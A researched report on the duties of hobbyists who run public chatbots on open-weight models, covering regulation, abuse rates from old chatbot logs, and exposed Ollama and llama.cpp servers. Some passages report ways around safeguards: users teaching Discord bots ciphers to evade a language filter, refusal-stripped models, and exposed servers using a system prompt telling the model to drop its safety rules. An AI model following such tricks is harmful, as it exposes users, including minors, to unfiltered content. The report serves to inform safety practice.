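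Regulators could require the original developers to guard against later changes to their models. This keeps the number of regulated parties small, but Williams and colleagues admit that many of the possible duties would be impractical for open-weight models. Before release, a developer can still test how easily someone could make the model more dangerous. It can also leave a margin of safety and publish what it learns.

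The approach that burdens hobbyists least is to pass no new regulation and instead clarify how existing liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance. But careless people can ignore guidance, and courts usually act only after someone has been hurt.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and duties on the original developers whenever governments regulate them. Direct rules for downstream developers would come later, if harm from modified models justified them. These rules would cover only people who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the result might be unacceptably risky. Those people would have to register and show that they had kept the risk acceptable.

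Mira's owner would almost certainly be exempt, because regulators are mainly interested in much more powerful models. It is also unclear whether the owner counts as a downstream developer. The paper excludes people who use a model as it is, but its examples of modification include prompting, which is how Mira got her character. Someone who removed the refusals from a powerful regulated model and uploaded the result would be a much clearer target for regulation. This distinction is sensible because that person's decision could affect thousands of bots, while the owner's affects one.

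The suggested guidance would suit hobbyists better than the rules. It advises people to choose models whose developers provide technical documentation and accept incident reports, and to look into any change that may have increased the risk before going ahead. Mira's owner could follow the first part in an afternoon. The second is harder without a test, which the paper suggests the original developers should provide or recommend.

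### The persona the developer never sees

The main objection to this view is that the developer never sees the finished chatbot. It tested the model without Mira's name, backstory or manner, and cannot know that someone later made the chatbot flirtatious and gave teenagers access to it. Williams and colleagues accept that developers are unlikely to predict every modification.

Developers know that people will turn their models into characters, so they can test for this without foreseeing Mira specifically. The sample configuration in Ollama's documentation, for example, turns a model into Super Mario. A developer could test a model with a few hundred varied personas, including romantic and cruel ones, and with users who say they are thirteen. It could then publish which personas weakened the model's refusals. The tests would miss some combinations, but Mira's owner would learn far more from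 the results than from an afternoon of trial and error.

Developers and distributors could also make the safer choice the easier one. A developer could supply a tested system prompt for characters that talk to strangers. A runtime could offer to load a guard model along with the main one, so that owners would have to opt out. A hub could ask everyone who uploads an altered model to say what they changed and whether they repeated the safety tests, though it would struggle to check the answers. Casper and colleagues say that Hugging Face already finds it hard to identify models that break its rules, and that tracing the ancestry of every model on such a site would take millions of comparisons.

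Warnings also have to reach people after the download. An engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed worked for a company that offered its software both as a free download and through email sign-up. He preferred sign-up because the company then knew who its users were and could write to them. A developer that offered the same choice could tell Mira's owner about a newly discovered fault, but not the many people who got the model from someone else's copy.

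Safer defaults could also backfire. Williams and colleagues worry that strict duties would lead developers to restrict their models too much. A hobbyist whose model will not play a villain may switch to a version modified to remove refusals, including those that protected users. Developers therefore have a reason to make safeguards precise enough that ordinary hobbyists will want to keep them.

Even with good defaults, the owner still has decisions to make, and bad decisions are harder to excuse when the owner is better informed. If the developer has clearly warned that romantic personas make the model behave less safely with minors, an owner who reads the warning and makes Mira flirtatious anyway can't blame the developer for failing to warn them.

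## The view that individuals should carry only light duties

Some people think both of those views ask too much of someone like Mira's owner. They value hobby chatbots as a way to learn, experiment and write. A persona is a kind of fiction, and novelists do not have to show that their villains are harmless before they publish. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that when people can use a model only through the company that owns it, the company alone decides what the model may say, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can set different limits.

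Supporters of light duties also doubt that a bot with 300 members adds much to the harm people can already do or encounter online. They regard the person who abuses a bot as the wrongdoer, and they expect that rules written for companies would make volunteers give up rather than take more care.

### How much harm one more bot adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging the release of model weights by its marginal risk, which is the extra risk of misuse that open models add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds little risk, however dangerous the information is.

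The test has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, estimates the existing risk, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop users could already produce these, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, and many of the models run on an ordinary laptop. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. Models have become far better at finding flaws since that assessment in February 2024.

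The test was meant for decisions about releasing models, but the same steps work for a single bot.

| Step | A member wants a cruel message about a classmate | A lonely 14-year-old chats privately with a flirtatious Mira every night |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A teenager with no special skills | No hostile user; the harm is dependence or sexual conversation |
| Existing risk | High: the member can write the message or ask another chatbot | Other companion bots exist, but this member may never have looked for one |
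| Existing defences | Server moderators, Discord's reporting tools, the school | Parents, if they know; moderators cannot see the chat |
| Added risk | Small | Possibly large for this member |
| Ease of defence | The owner can block the member | The owner can close private chats or drop the flirting |
| Uncertainty | Whether Mira's message is crueller than the member's own | The member's age and state of mind |

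The test supports light duties in the first case but not in the second. The second case also falls outside the test as Kapoor and colleagues defined it, because they were concerned with deliberate misuse and the teenager is not misusing anything.

The result also depends heavily on what the hobby bot is compared with. If companies stop their chatbots from flirting with minors, a hobby bot that still does so adds more risk than before, even though nobody has changed it. If the comparison is with all the hobby bots already running, each new one looks harmless, no matter how many there are. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the test does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of.

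Even a low marginal risk does not settle who is to blame, as the dispute over GPT-4chan showed.

### Software freedom and the user's responsibility

Many open-source developers think users are responsible for misuse. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people from a project that makes deepfake software, which puts one person's face on another's body in a video. They cite a 2019 study that found that 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders opposed that use and banned people who asked for help with it, but did not believe they could prevent it.

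One argument for light duties is that free-software licences protect what the movement calls Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence term that forbids torture, because it thinks nobody could enforce one. Another worry is that if one author banned use in war and another banned use in meat production, people would find it almost impossible to comply with every licence and would turn to proprietary software.

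Participants compared their software to paint and Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. Many thought deepfakes would spread whether or not they worked on them. The leaders had discussed a pornography filter but expected people to remove it or switch to a copy of the project with no rules. They could still choose whom to help, and one leader said: "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you." A leader who sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports ignored them because the reports helped him improve the software.

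Widder and colleagues point out that one leader who lamented his lack of control had helped to choose the licence. They also argue that a removable filter can reduce misuse, since removing it takes time and skill. One participant thought a restriction would stop many people, because those who wanted pornography cared little about how the software worked. Outside pressure also influenced the leaders, who published their rules partly because Google had dropped the project from its search results and GitHub, which hosts the code, had put it behind a login page.

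Eleven interviews in one project, which the researchers chose because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, cannot represent open-source developers in general. The arguments also apply better to people who give software away than to Mira's owner, who runs the program for everyone else. One participant noted that deepfake apps can filter pictures if they process them on a central server. Mira's owner can use a filter too, and members cannot remove it from a program on somebody else's computer, though they can look for another bot.

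### What volunteers did when new rules arrived

The claim that company rules drive volunteers away is easier to check, because something similar happened to internet forums in the UK. The first main duties under the Online Safety Act took effect there in March 2025. The Act covers services where users can see what other users post, including those run by volunteers. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) cites a government estimate of 25,000 UK providers in scope, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees.

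Every provider, whatever its size, had to assess the risk of 17 priority categories of illegal content, according to the law firm Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1*. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Peter Bhat Harkins, who runs the technology forum Lobsters, counted 250 pages of law and more than 3,000 pages of guidance from the regulator, Ofcom. He said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that a hobby site could not comply.

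Attenborough (2025) reports in *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws* that dozens of small forums closed or blocked British users. The operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced the closure of about 300 forums with a total of some 275,000 monthly users. In the announcement, *this morning I've made the choice to close 300 forum sites*, the operator describes freely giving time and money to run forums for 28 years.

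Some of these decisions did not last. Harkins dropped a plan to block British users after concluding that the risk to Lobsters was low. Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* records that Ready To Go, a football forum that had announced it would close, still had recent posts in late March 2025, and that the Chaos Engine forum set up an invitation-only replacement.

The Hamster Forum's owner gives the fullest account, in a discussion among forum owners called *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*. The forum had about 850 members when it closed in March 2025. It reopened in May with 45 of them and had 622 members about a year after closing. The owner switched off private messaging. A second forum the owner had closed stayed shut, and its members moved to Discord, which the owner described as "not the same".

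The Act was sometimes only part of the cause. Eastleigh Online, a local forum, said its activity had declined before the risk of failing to comply became the deciding factor.

Other volunteers stayed open and complied. In *Keeping an Independent Discussion Forum Alive Under the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), the administrator of The Philosophy Forum lists what this involved: written rules, a minimum age of 13, a button for reporting posts, documented moderation, prompt removal of illegal content and openness about decisions. The administrator also wrote a risk assessment for children and moved the forum to software that logs moderators' actions. The administrator says the Act's vague wording led people to overestimate what it required, and advises them not to panic.

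It also says that Ofcom had not pursued small community forums, though there may be exceptions. Muffett, a blogger, quotes an unverified Reddit post in which someone says they run an old Canadian forum about depression and had received several letters from Ofcom.

These accounts support the claim about burden, but some people quit out of fear and uncertainty before anyone had asked them to do anything, so clear rules might have kept more of them. But Mira's owner has no moderators to share the work, as The Philosophy Forum did. None of the accounts shows whether members became safer. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, argues that the Act pushes people from safe small sites to large commercial ones. If Mira closed, regular users might likewise turn to a company's companion app, which could be better supervised or could do more to keep them talking.

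### Companies that profit from attachment

That possibility is one reason to direct the strictest rules at companies. *The Sad and Dangerous Reality Behind 'Her'* (2025), a New York Times essay by the head of the chatbot-hosting company Pandorabots, argues that emotional attachment keeps people using a product, and that companies with large stores of data know far more than the public about how to create that attachment. It proposes warning labels, time limits, age checks for adults-only access, and liability rules that require companies to prove their products are safe, rather than requiring users to prove harm.

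Mira's owner earns nothing when a member stays up until three in the morning, and has no department studying how to encourage this. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on companies first. But the essay calls for "universal laws for A.I. companions" and does not exempt bots that make no money.

Its account of Pandorabots' experience also poses a problem for hobbyists. The company never intended its bot Kuki to be a girlfriend and banned pornographic use from the start, yet users kept trying to start romances with it. Timeouts and age gates failed to deter the most persistent users, many of whom were young teenagers. Attachment can therefore develop without a profit motive or a romantic persona, and an owner who never wanted it may still have to deal with it.

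### How light a duty can be

A small audience can include vulnerable people. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) notes that Discord, Reddit and Twitch allow users as young as 13 to volunteer as moderators. The moderator of Mira's channel might therefore be a child. A specialised service can also do grave harm. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* ended in a £950,000 penalty, which the regulator justified by the seriousness of the breaches and the risk to individuals. Ofcom has had a taskforce for "small but risky" services since 2024.

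The reach of many small bots also adds up. A thousand bots like Mira would reach 300,000 people, more than the LFGSS network did. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a similar accumulation in the making of sexual deepfakes, where forums rely on model hosts, guide writers and general-purpose tools. It warns against extending liability so broadly that the rules themselves cause harm.

Supporters of light duties can answer that developers should deal with the combined effect, because they supply all thousand bots. This is close to the view that developers carry the main duty, and it requires developers to tell hobbyists which duties remain theirs. Kapoor and colleagues say that the division of responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model is unclear. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) examined 265 documents and found that they mostly describe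 problems and forbid uses, and that their few suggestions for reducing risk are seldom specific enough to act on.

"Light" also needs a definition. *Online Safety Act*, a post on the forum infosec.pub, reproduces a proposal to exempt services with up to about 15,000 monthly users if the provider reasonably believes that the risk is low or absent. Ofcom could still impose duties on a particular service if it had evidence of greater risk. Mira is far below the limit, so her exemption would depend more on her persona and audience than on her size. An owner who lets teenagers chat privately with a flirtatious character would struggle to call the risk low.

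Based on the Philosophy Forum's list, a light duty might require Mira's owner to write a page of rules, set a minimum age, give members a way to reach a human, promise to act on complaints and think honestly about what might go wrong for a child. This would take perhaps a weekend, plus the time needed to act on complaints.

Whether it would be enough depends on five questions that divide the three views:

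- Can a hobbyist foresee trouble? If people abuse almost every public chatbot, an owner who made no plans for it was careless. If abuse is rare or takes unpredictable forms, the owner is harder to blame.
- How serious is the trouble? A rude reply may call for no more than an apology and a better prompt. Harm to a child or a suicidal user would justify much stricter duties, even for a very small bot.
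- Does the choice of persona change the risk? If it does, more of the responsibility belongs to the owner, who wrote the persona. If the underlying model matters far more, the developer's share grows.
- Do cheap safeguards work? It is reasonable to expect an unpaid person to install a filter that runs on a home computer and catches most dangerous messages. A filter that misses most of them, or blocks half of all ordinary conversation, is a poor basis for a duty.
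- Does any rule reach the hobbyist? If licences, platforms and the law rarely affect someone like Mira's owner, strict duties will bind mainly the people who were already careful.

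## Whether abuse can be foreseen: records from hobby chatbots since 1997

Botmasters have known for more than twenty years that some people who talk to a public chatbot will insult it, threaten it or ask it for sex. The proportion is less certain. Richard Wallace told Slashdot, a technology news site, in 2002 that 10% to 20% of A.L.I.C.E.'s users were abusive, meaning they used vulgar, scatological or pornographic language. Siegel cites a wider estimate in an article on the ethics of chatbots, from the researcher Sheryl Brahnam, that 10% to 50% of people's interactions with conversational programs are abusive.

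The estimates vary partly because some count users and others count conversations, messages or words. They also cover very different bots, including hobby projects, bots that belonged to universities, and one meant to sell carbon offsets.

### One day in Jabberwacky's log

The most detailed early record comes from Jabberwacky, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter put online in 1997. He made it as his own project for entertainment, though its website also described some commercial tools. Like its successor, Cleverbot, Jabberwacky reused what people had typed instead of using AIML. A filter removed most of the obscenities and insults, so the bot had almost nothing about sex to reuse.

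De Angeli and Carpenter, in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, analysed the log for 22 November 2004. It recorded 716 visits to the chat page, 200 of which contained no conversation. They selected 146 conversations from different internet addresses, including all 103 with more than 20 user messages and a random selection of shorter ones. Ten were mostly in languages other than English. Of the remaining 136, 14 were mainly about hard-core sex, which is about 10%, though the paper reports 11%.

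Choosing conversations for their length probably made the 11% figure too low. The sexual conversations averaged only ten turns, while users in the whole sample typed 41 messages on average, so several of the 14 must have come from the 43 short conversations. The full log contained hundreds more short conversations, and if those were similar, the share for the whole day was higher.

De Angeli and Carpenter also reduced users' words to their stems, so that "insult" and "insulting" count as one, and examined the 147 most common stems that could be nouns, verbs or adjectives. About 10% of these stems were abusive, which doesn't mean that a tenth of users' messages were. Tysome, who reported the study for *Times Higher Education*, misreported the figure as 10% of all the words used. "Liar" appeared 22 times, often because Jabberwacky had contradicted itself, and "stupid" 19 times. The most common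 obscenity appeared 70 times, compared with 86 for "love".

De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, give the same two percentages for Jabberwacky. They probably used the same log, so their study should not count as separate confirmation.

In one of De Angeli's earlier studies, volunteers talked to a chatbot for a week and handed in their logs. They were abusive less often than Jabberwacky's users, and their abuse was milder. De Angeli and Carpenter suspect that people restrain themselves when they know someone is watching. If Mira's owner tests the bot on a few friends who know that the owner will read the log, the owner will learn little about how strangers will treat it.

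### Why ConvAbuse does not give a rate

Researchers who wanted to train software to recognise abuse later collected larger sets of messages. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) uses conversations with three systems, none of them a hobby project. Alana v2 was a university team's entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which owners of Amazon's Alexa devices talk to students' chatbots. The Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Slovenia, hosted a version of ELIZA. The software company Rasa built CarbonBot to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to offset the carbon from their flights.

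Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 examples, with at least three students judging each one. Of their 20,710 labels, 20.4% marked a message as abusive. This figure doesn't show how common abuse is in messages to chatbots, because the researchers deliberately looked for abuse by searching the Alana and ELIZA conversations for 265 patterns that matched profanities and 1,532 terms from a public list of hate speech. They then sorted the conversations into six groups, from those with no listed terms to those with such terms in 25% of sentences, and drew messages at random from each group.

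Suppose 95% of conversations contain no listed term and researchers draw equally from all six groups. Five-sixths of their sample will then come from the other 5% of conversations. This is a sensible way to collect many kinds of abuse, but the proportion of abuse in the sample mostly reflects how the researchers drew it.

CarbonBot had so few messages that the researchers labelled all of them, and 6.7% of the labels marked abuse. This is the only one of the three figures that resembles a rate. It may be lower than Mira's owner should expect, because CarbonBot was a sales assistant that told people it was recording them for research.

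The students judged that 92% of the abuse targeted the system itself. About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment, 19% was sexism and 12% was insults to the bot's intelligence. Racist messages were rare and mostly concerned someone other than the bot. But all three systems talked to people one at a time. An abusive member of Mira's server can reach 299 other people, so more of the abuse there may target humans.

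In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) searched 600,000 conversations between American users and an Alexa Prize bot for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5%. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) found offensive language in more than 10% of conversations with another Alexa Prize bot.

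### Kuki and the other bots on Pandorabots

Of these bots, Kuki (formerly Mitsuku) is the most like Mira, because one person created it as a hobby and gave it a friendly character. According to VentureBeat, Steve Worswick was producing music when he found Pandorabots, where anyone could make a chatbot for free. In 2004 he put a teddy bear bot on his music website. It attracted more attention than his music, so he gave up producing and later created Mitsuku in AIML. *Mitsuku Chatbot Wins Loebner Prize 2013* (mikejuk, 2013) noted that he still considered Mitsuku a hobby when it won a contest for humanlike chatbots in 2013. Worswick later joined Pandorabots' staff, and *How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?* (Link, 2020) reports that he had spent more than 15 years on the bot's dialogue.

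Worswick says about 30% of Kuki's conversations involve abuse. New Statesman (2021) gives about 5% for Alexa. Cercas Curry and Rieser also cite the 30% figure but do not explain how Worswick arrived at it. A botmaster who reads logs may recognise abuse that a keyword search misses, and Kuki's persona as a young woman may also have raised the figure.

Pandorabots' own figures are similar. In The New York Times, the company's head wrote that a third of Kuki's conversations resembled one in which a man begged for sexual messages and videos. Over two decades, people sent more than 100 billion messages to the bots on its platform, and at least a quarter were attempts to start a romantic or sexual exchange. The essay does not explain how the company sorted the messages.

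Many of those 25 billion messages were probably not abusive. People told Kuki "I love you" tens of millions of times, and some wrote to thank the company because the bot had helped them through suicidal thoughts or addiction. But other users returned every day to act out rapes and murders for hours. The total also covers hundreds of thousands of other bots, many made by hobbyists on the free service.

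| Bot | Kind of project | Reported figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.L.I.C.E. | Wallace's own project with volunteers, in AIML | 10–20% abusive | Users, by Wallace's estimate |
| Jabberwacky | One programmer's project, not in AIML | 11% mainly about hard-core sex | English conversations in a one-day sample |
| ELIZA copy | Academic | 21.2% abusive | Labels, after a keyword search |
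| Alana v2 | Academic, for a competition | 27.2% abusive | Labels, after a keyword search |
| CarbonBot | Company | 6.7% abusive | Labels, with no keyword search |
| Kuki | Began as a hobby, later a company product, in AIML | About 30% abusive | Conversations, by Worswick's account |
| All Pandorabots bots | Hobby and commercial, AIML hosting service | At least 25% romantic or sexual | Messages, by the company's account |

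### What botmasters tried

When botmasters found abuse in their logs, they wrote replies to it. Kuki, for example, might warn someone who tries to kiss it that they could get an electric shock. Jabberwacky could reply only with what its users had taught it. One man who wanted sex turned down its suggestion that they debate the matter philosophically instead.

The quality of hand-written replies depends on the botmaster's judgement. For *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser sent a range of chatbots 35 prompts based on real harassment. They found that A.L.I.C.E. tended to play along or flirt when someone made a sexual comment, even though its botmaster could have read and changed every such reply.

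Botmasters also learned not to let strangers teach a bot unsupervised. In *Anatomy of ALICE*, Wallace warned that many users deliberately feed a bot false information, so somebody has to review what it learns. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 without such a review. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes how people flooded Tay with hateful messages within hours and it began to repeat what they had taught it. MIT Technology Review wrote that such behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft", and cited an expert who said Tay should have had filters and stock replies for words such as "genocide".

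Mitsuku, a bot that began on a music fan's website, faced similar attacks without becoming hateful, according to the summary of Worswick's talk *How to Build a Good Product* (2018). In another talk, *Designing an Ethical Chatbot*, Worswick gave other developers tips for keeping a bot family friendly when trolls try to corrupt it.

Nobody can teach Mira permanently in this way, because conversations do not change the model's weights, but a user can still make it misbehave within a conversation. skuqre's *AI Chatbot Rules*, which cover several chatbots in a Discord community, complain that users often teach the bots ciphers to get past a language filter. The bots then behave out of character and confuse other members. The rules ask people not to do this too much, and the server's moderators can ban those who persist.

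Pandorabots had more resources than a Discord community, but its timeouts and age gates still did not stop the most motivated users, many of them young teenagers. When it wrote replies to deflect sexual requests, users found new ways to ask for nude pictures. The company could not see how to police millions of conversations without invading people's privacy, and it stopped marketing its chatbot Kuki in 2024.

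The measures failed with these users, but we don't know how many others gave up after a timeout, so the measures may still have helped. Mira's owner also has the advantage of being able to block a member's Discord account. A determined teenager can open another account, but the owner of a 300-member server has a reasonable chance of noticing.

### Which replies discourage abuse

Cercas Curry and Rieser collected 2,441 replies that 17 chatbots, including Alexa, A.L.I.C.E. and five adult bots, gave to abusive messages. They then asked 472 people to rate how acceptable the replies would be at work. Polite refusals scored highest, at 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by no answer at all, at 0.45. Flirting and returning the insult scored lowest, at 0.34 each.

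These differences are fairly small, and opinions varied with the rater and the message. People aged 45 and over strongly disliked jokes in reply to harassment, while younger people rated them quite well. After a demand for sex, raters slightly preferred an evasive answer to a polite refusal. An office is a stricter setting than a Discord server, so the ratings may be too low for a Discord bot that answers an insult with a joke.

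Clean training data does not guarantee clean conversations. In the study, the researchers trained one of their models on Reddit posts after removing those with abusive words, yet 44% of its replies to harassment could pass for flirting. When a user said that they loved watching porn, it answered "Please tell me more about that!", which contains nothing offensive in itself. That model was far more primitive than Mira's, but Mira's owner might also write a system prompt telling the chatbot to be warm and curious, without considering how this will sound to someone who wants a sexual conversation.

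Li and colleagues measured what users did after abusing a bot, which matters more to its owner than what onlookers think. From May to August 2020, their Alexa Prize bot checked conversations for common offensive phrases. When a user said one, the bot chose a type of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then checked whether the user said anything else offensive. They recorded 13,276 offensive conversations.

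| Reply to an offensive remark | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|
| Asks the user why they said it | 95% |
| Declines to talk about it | 92% |
| Declines, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Says the remark is inappropriate, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Says sorry to disappoint, then changes the subject | 43% |
| Declines, uses the person's name, then changes the subject | 41% |

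Following "I'd rather not talk about that" with a change of subject, such as "So, who's your favorite musician?", cut repeat offences by about half. A sympathetic tone reduced them by only another 3.5 percentage points, which was not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The bot could use a name only if the person had offered one, and people who introduce themselves may differ from those who do not.

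Asking abusers to explain an offensive remark failed because it invited them to repeat it. Telling them that the remark was inappropriate worked as well as politely avoiding it, provided the bot then changed the subject. A bot can therefore object with little or no increase in abuse, which matters because Li and colleagues worry about replies that never object. Alexa has a female voice by default, more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and a bot that cheerfully changes the subject may suggest that women let such remarks pass.

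Mira's owner could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to object briefly and then ask about something else. This would take a minute, though Mira might not follow it every time. Li and colleagues tested scripted replies on a voice device, but only looked at the rest of the same conversation, so they did not learn whether people came back the next day and behaved better. About two in five users offended again even after the best replies.

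### Who might be harmed when people abuse a bot

Writing in 2018, Cercas Curry and Rieser were concerned for people and said the well-being of the systems they tested was "not in question". They cite evidence that people carry habits from dealing with machines into how they treat each other, including reports that children had picked up bad manners from voice assistants. The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, considers both the possibility that practising cruelty may make someone crueller and the possibility that taking out anger on a chatbot may spare a partner or friend.

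Neither effect has much direct evidence. The argument about habits relies partly on studies of video games, and the argument about venting is mostly a guess. Pandorabots' staff, who had years of logs, said they agonised over how to tell a healthy outlet from a dangerous preoccupation. Mira's owner, with less experience and no training, is unlikely to do better from a few lines of chat.

The effect on bystanders is easier to see. Futurism's *Men are creating AI girlfriends and then verbally abusing them* (2022) describes users of Replika, a companion app, who insulted their chatbots and posted the results on Reddit. One man said he had berated his for hours. Members who come to a shared channel to talk to Mira have less choice about seeing such abuse than people who open a Reddit thread.

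The person who reads a chatbot's logs can also be a bystander to abuse. Amanda Cercas Curry told the New Statesman that she had expected to find technical faults in transcripts but instead found people threatening to rape the bot. A hobbyist who conscientiously reviews Mira's conversations will sooner or later read something similar, alone. Advice to monitor a bot seldom mentions this.

Some people also think a language model might have interests that abuse could harm. This is much more controversial, but Mira's owner does not need to settle it, because concern for users and bystanders is already a reason to discourage abuse.

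### What a hobbyist can be expected to know

These records are old enough, and similar enough, that anyone who opens a chatbot to strangers has good reason to expect some of them to abuse it. They cover voice assistants and text bots, scripted bots and learning ones, and a sales assistant with nothing sexual about it. In a discussion on the blog Grand Text Auto (2005), a bot-maker said newcomers found it hard to believe that people would try to break a bot on purpose. At about the same time, De Angeli and Carpenter advised makers to plan how their bots would respond to abuse.

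Even a low rate of abuse adds up to many abusive conversations. Suppose each of Mira's 300 members has one conversation with it a day. If 5% are abusive, as in Cercas Curry and Rieser's count, that is 15 a day, and at Worswick's 30% it is 90. Members of a small server who know one another may behave far better than anonymous visitors to a website, but even 1% would mean three abusive conversations a day, or more than a thousand a year.

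Given Kuki's record, an owner should also expect users, including some teenagers, to make sexual advances to a character that was never meant to invite them. Launching Mira on a server with teenagers would be careless without first deciding what it should say to them, who can block a user and whether to allow private chats.

It is less reasonable to expect the owner to have read any of this research. Someone who installs Ollama may never have heard of Jabberwacky, and can have a bot running before seeing any warning about its users. Even an owner who expects trolls might not guess that asking one to explain himself makes things worse. Developers and runtime authors could add that advice to the documentation hobbyists already read, with almost no effort.

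The owner also cannot predict which member will become abusive. These records do not show how often such conversations lead to serious harm, because the researchers counted what people typed and did not follow them afterwards.

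## What public deployments of open models look like, and what harm is documented

Chatbot owners' logs record what people type, but not how many of them come to harm. When a bot runs on a downloaded model, researchers seldom have the logs, because they stay on the owner's disk. According to NPR, it is hard to get a full picture of how people use such models, which run on their own computers and don't need the internet. Most of the evidence comes from owners who left something publicly accessible, often by accident, and from a few bots that made the news.

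### 175,108 machines that answered

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet, spent 293 days looking for Ollama installations that strangers could reach. They found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while 13%, or about 23,000 machines, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for about 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

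Probably far fewer than the 175,108 machines in the SentinelLABS total were online at once. The scan averaged about 25,000 observations a day, so if it recorded each machine roughly once a day, about that many were reachable on a typical day. UpGuard put the number at about 20,000 in 2025, almost three times as many as two months earlier. Internet providers also sometimes change the addresses of home connections, so SentinelLABS may have counted the same computer more than once.

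Mira, the invented Discord bot, uses a model typical of these machines. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit compression. The number of machines in people's homes is less certain. SentinelLABS found 56% of the machines on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same machines another way, only 32% counted as telecoms or residential, and another 32% were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. The home machines tended to store more models but were less often running one when the scan reached them, as one would expect of computers used for occasional experiments.

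About 48% of the machines advertised tool use, meaning that the model can use other software to do things such as run code or open a file. SentinelLABS considers tool use on a machine without a login the most serious risk it found. But advertising tool use shows only that the model supports tools, not that the owner has connected any. Mira only writes messages, yet its runtime would also advertise tool use if its model supported it.

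At least 201 machines, about one in 870, used a standard system prompt instructing the model to drop its safety rules. SentinelLABS treats this number as a minimum because it could read only exposed prompts. The count also leaves out owners who didn't need such a prompt because they had downloaded a model already modified to drop those rules.

### Why a reachable machine is not a public chatbot

A scan would not have counted Mira among the 175,108, because its runtime accepts connections only from the owner's computer and its front end reaches Discord through an outgoing connection. There could be thousands of similar bots on Discord and Telegram, and a scan would miss every one whose runtime is closed to outside connections.

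The scan also picks up many machines that don't host a public chatbot. One might run a company's internal assistant, and another might belong to a student who wanted to use a home computer from the university library. These owners have not invited the public, and some may not know that strangers can connect. Mira's owner, by contrast, invited 300 people, chose a character for them to talk to and can expect them to return.

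The dangers differ too. Besides the misuse of tools, SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use other people's machines to write spam or phishing messages, while the owner pays for the electricity. Traffic from a home connection also looks to most websites like an ordinary person's, which helps criminals avoid checks for bots. These risks are plausible, but SentinelLABS gives no example of anyone harmed by them.

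It is hard to find out who owns these machines. An internet address identifies a network, and only the company that runs the network knows which customer was using the address. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on how it classified them. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server after a complaint. But if the machine is in someone's home, a security team that discovers a problem usually has no contract or legal power to reach the owner. This difficulty is part of what SentinelLABS calls governance inversion, and it makes it harder in practice to hold owners responsible.

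### What leaked from llama.cpp servers

In March 2025, UpGuard found about 400 llama.cpp servers reachable over the internet, 117 of which had a debugging page that shows users' prompts switched on.

Most of the 117 showed no sign of real use. Fifty displayed the same stock test question about the uncertainty principle in physics, and 44 had no recorded prompt. A handful of others contained quiz questions, public documents or standard analyses of software flaws. At least 94 of the 117 therefore should not be counted as leaking chatbots.

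Three other servers ran chatbots for long erotic roleplays, each on its own model of 70 billion parameters or slightly more. Even at 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 35 gigabytes, more than almost any single home graphics card can hold. Whoever ran these bots had spent more on equipment than Mira's owner, or was renting it.

Two of the three were busy enough for UpGuard to study. In 24 hours it collected 952 messages from them, which belonged to 108 scenarios. One chat ran to 150 messages. Five of the scenarios involved children, and some of the text contained sexual content about fictional characters aged 7 to 12. UpGuard called the material "repellant, if not illegal".

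The researchers could not identify the people or services behind the leak. UpGuard's research director, Greg Pollock, told WIRED that it probably came from small set-ups, possibly run by individuals (*Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages*, 2025). The messages were in five languages, so the two servers probably had several users between them. Pollock also saw signs that people had uploaded some of the same characters to companion websites. The servers could have belonged to hobbyists, a small business or groups of friends.

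The AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 1020* shows how little is known about who was involved. It lists "users of llama.cpp servers" as the people who deployed the system, and also among its developers and those it harmed. An automatic classifier labeled the incident an unintentional breach of privacy, which describes the leak but not the roleplays about children.

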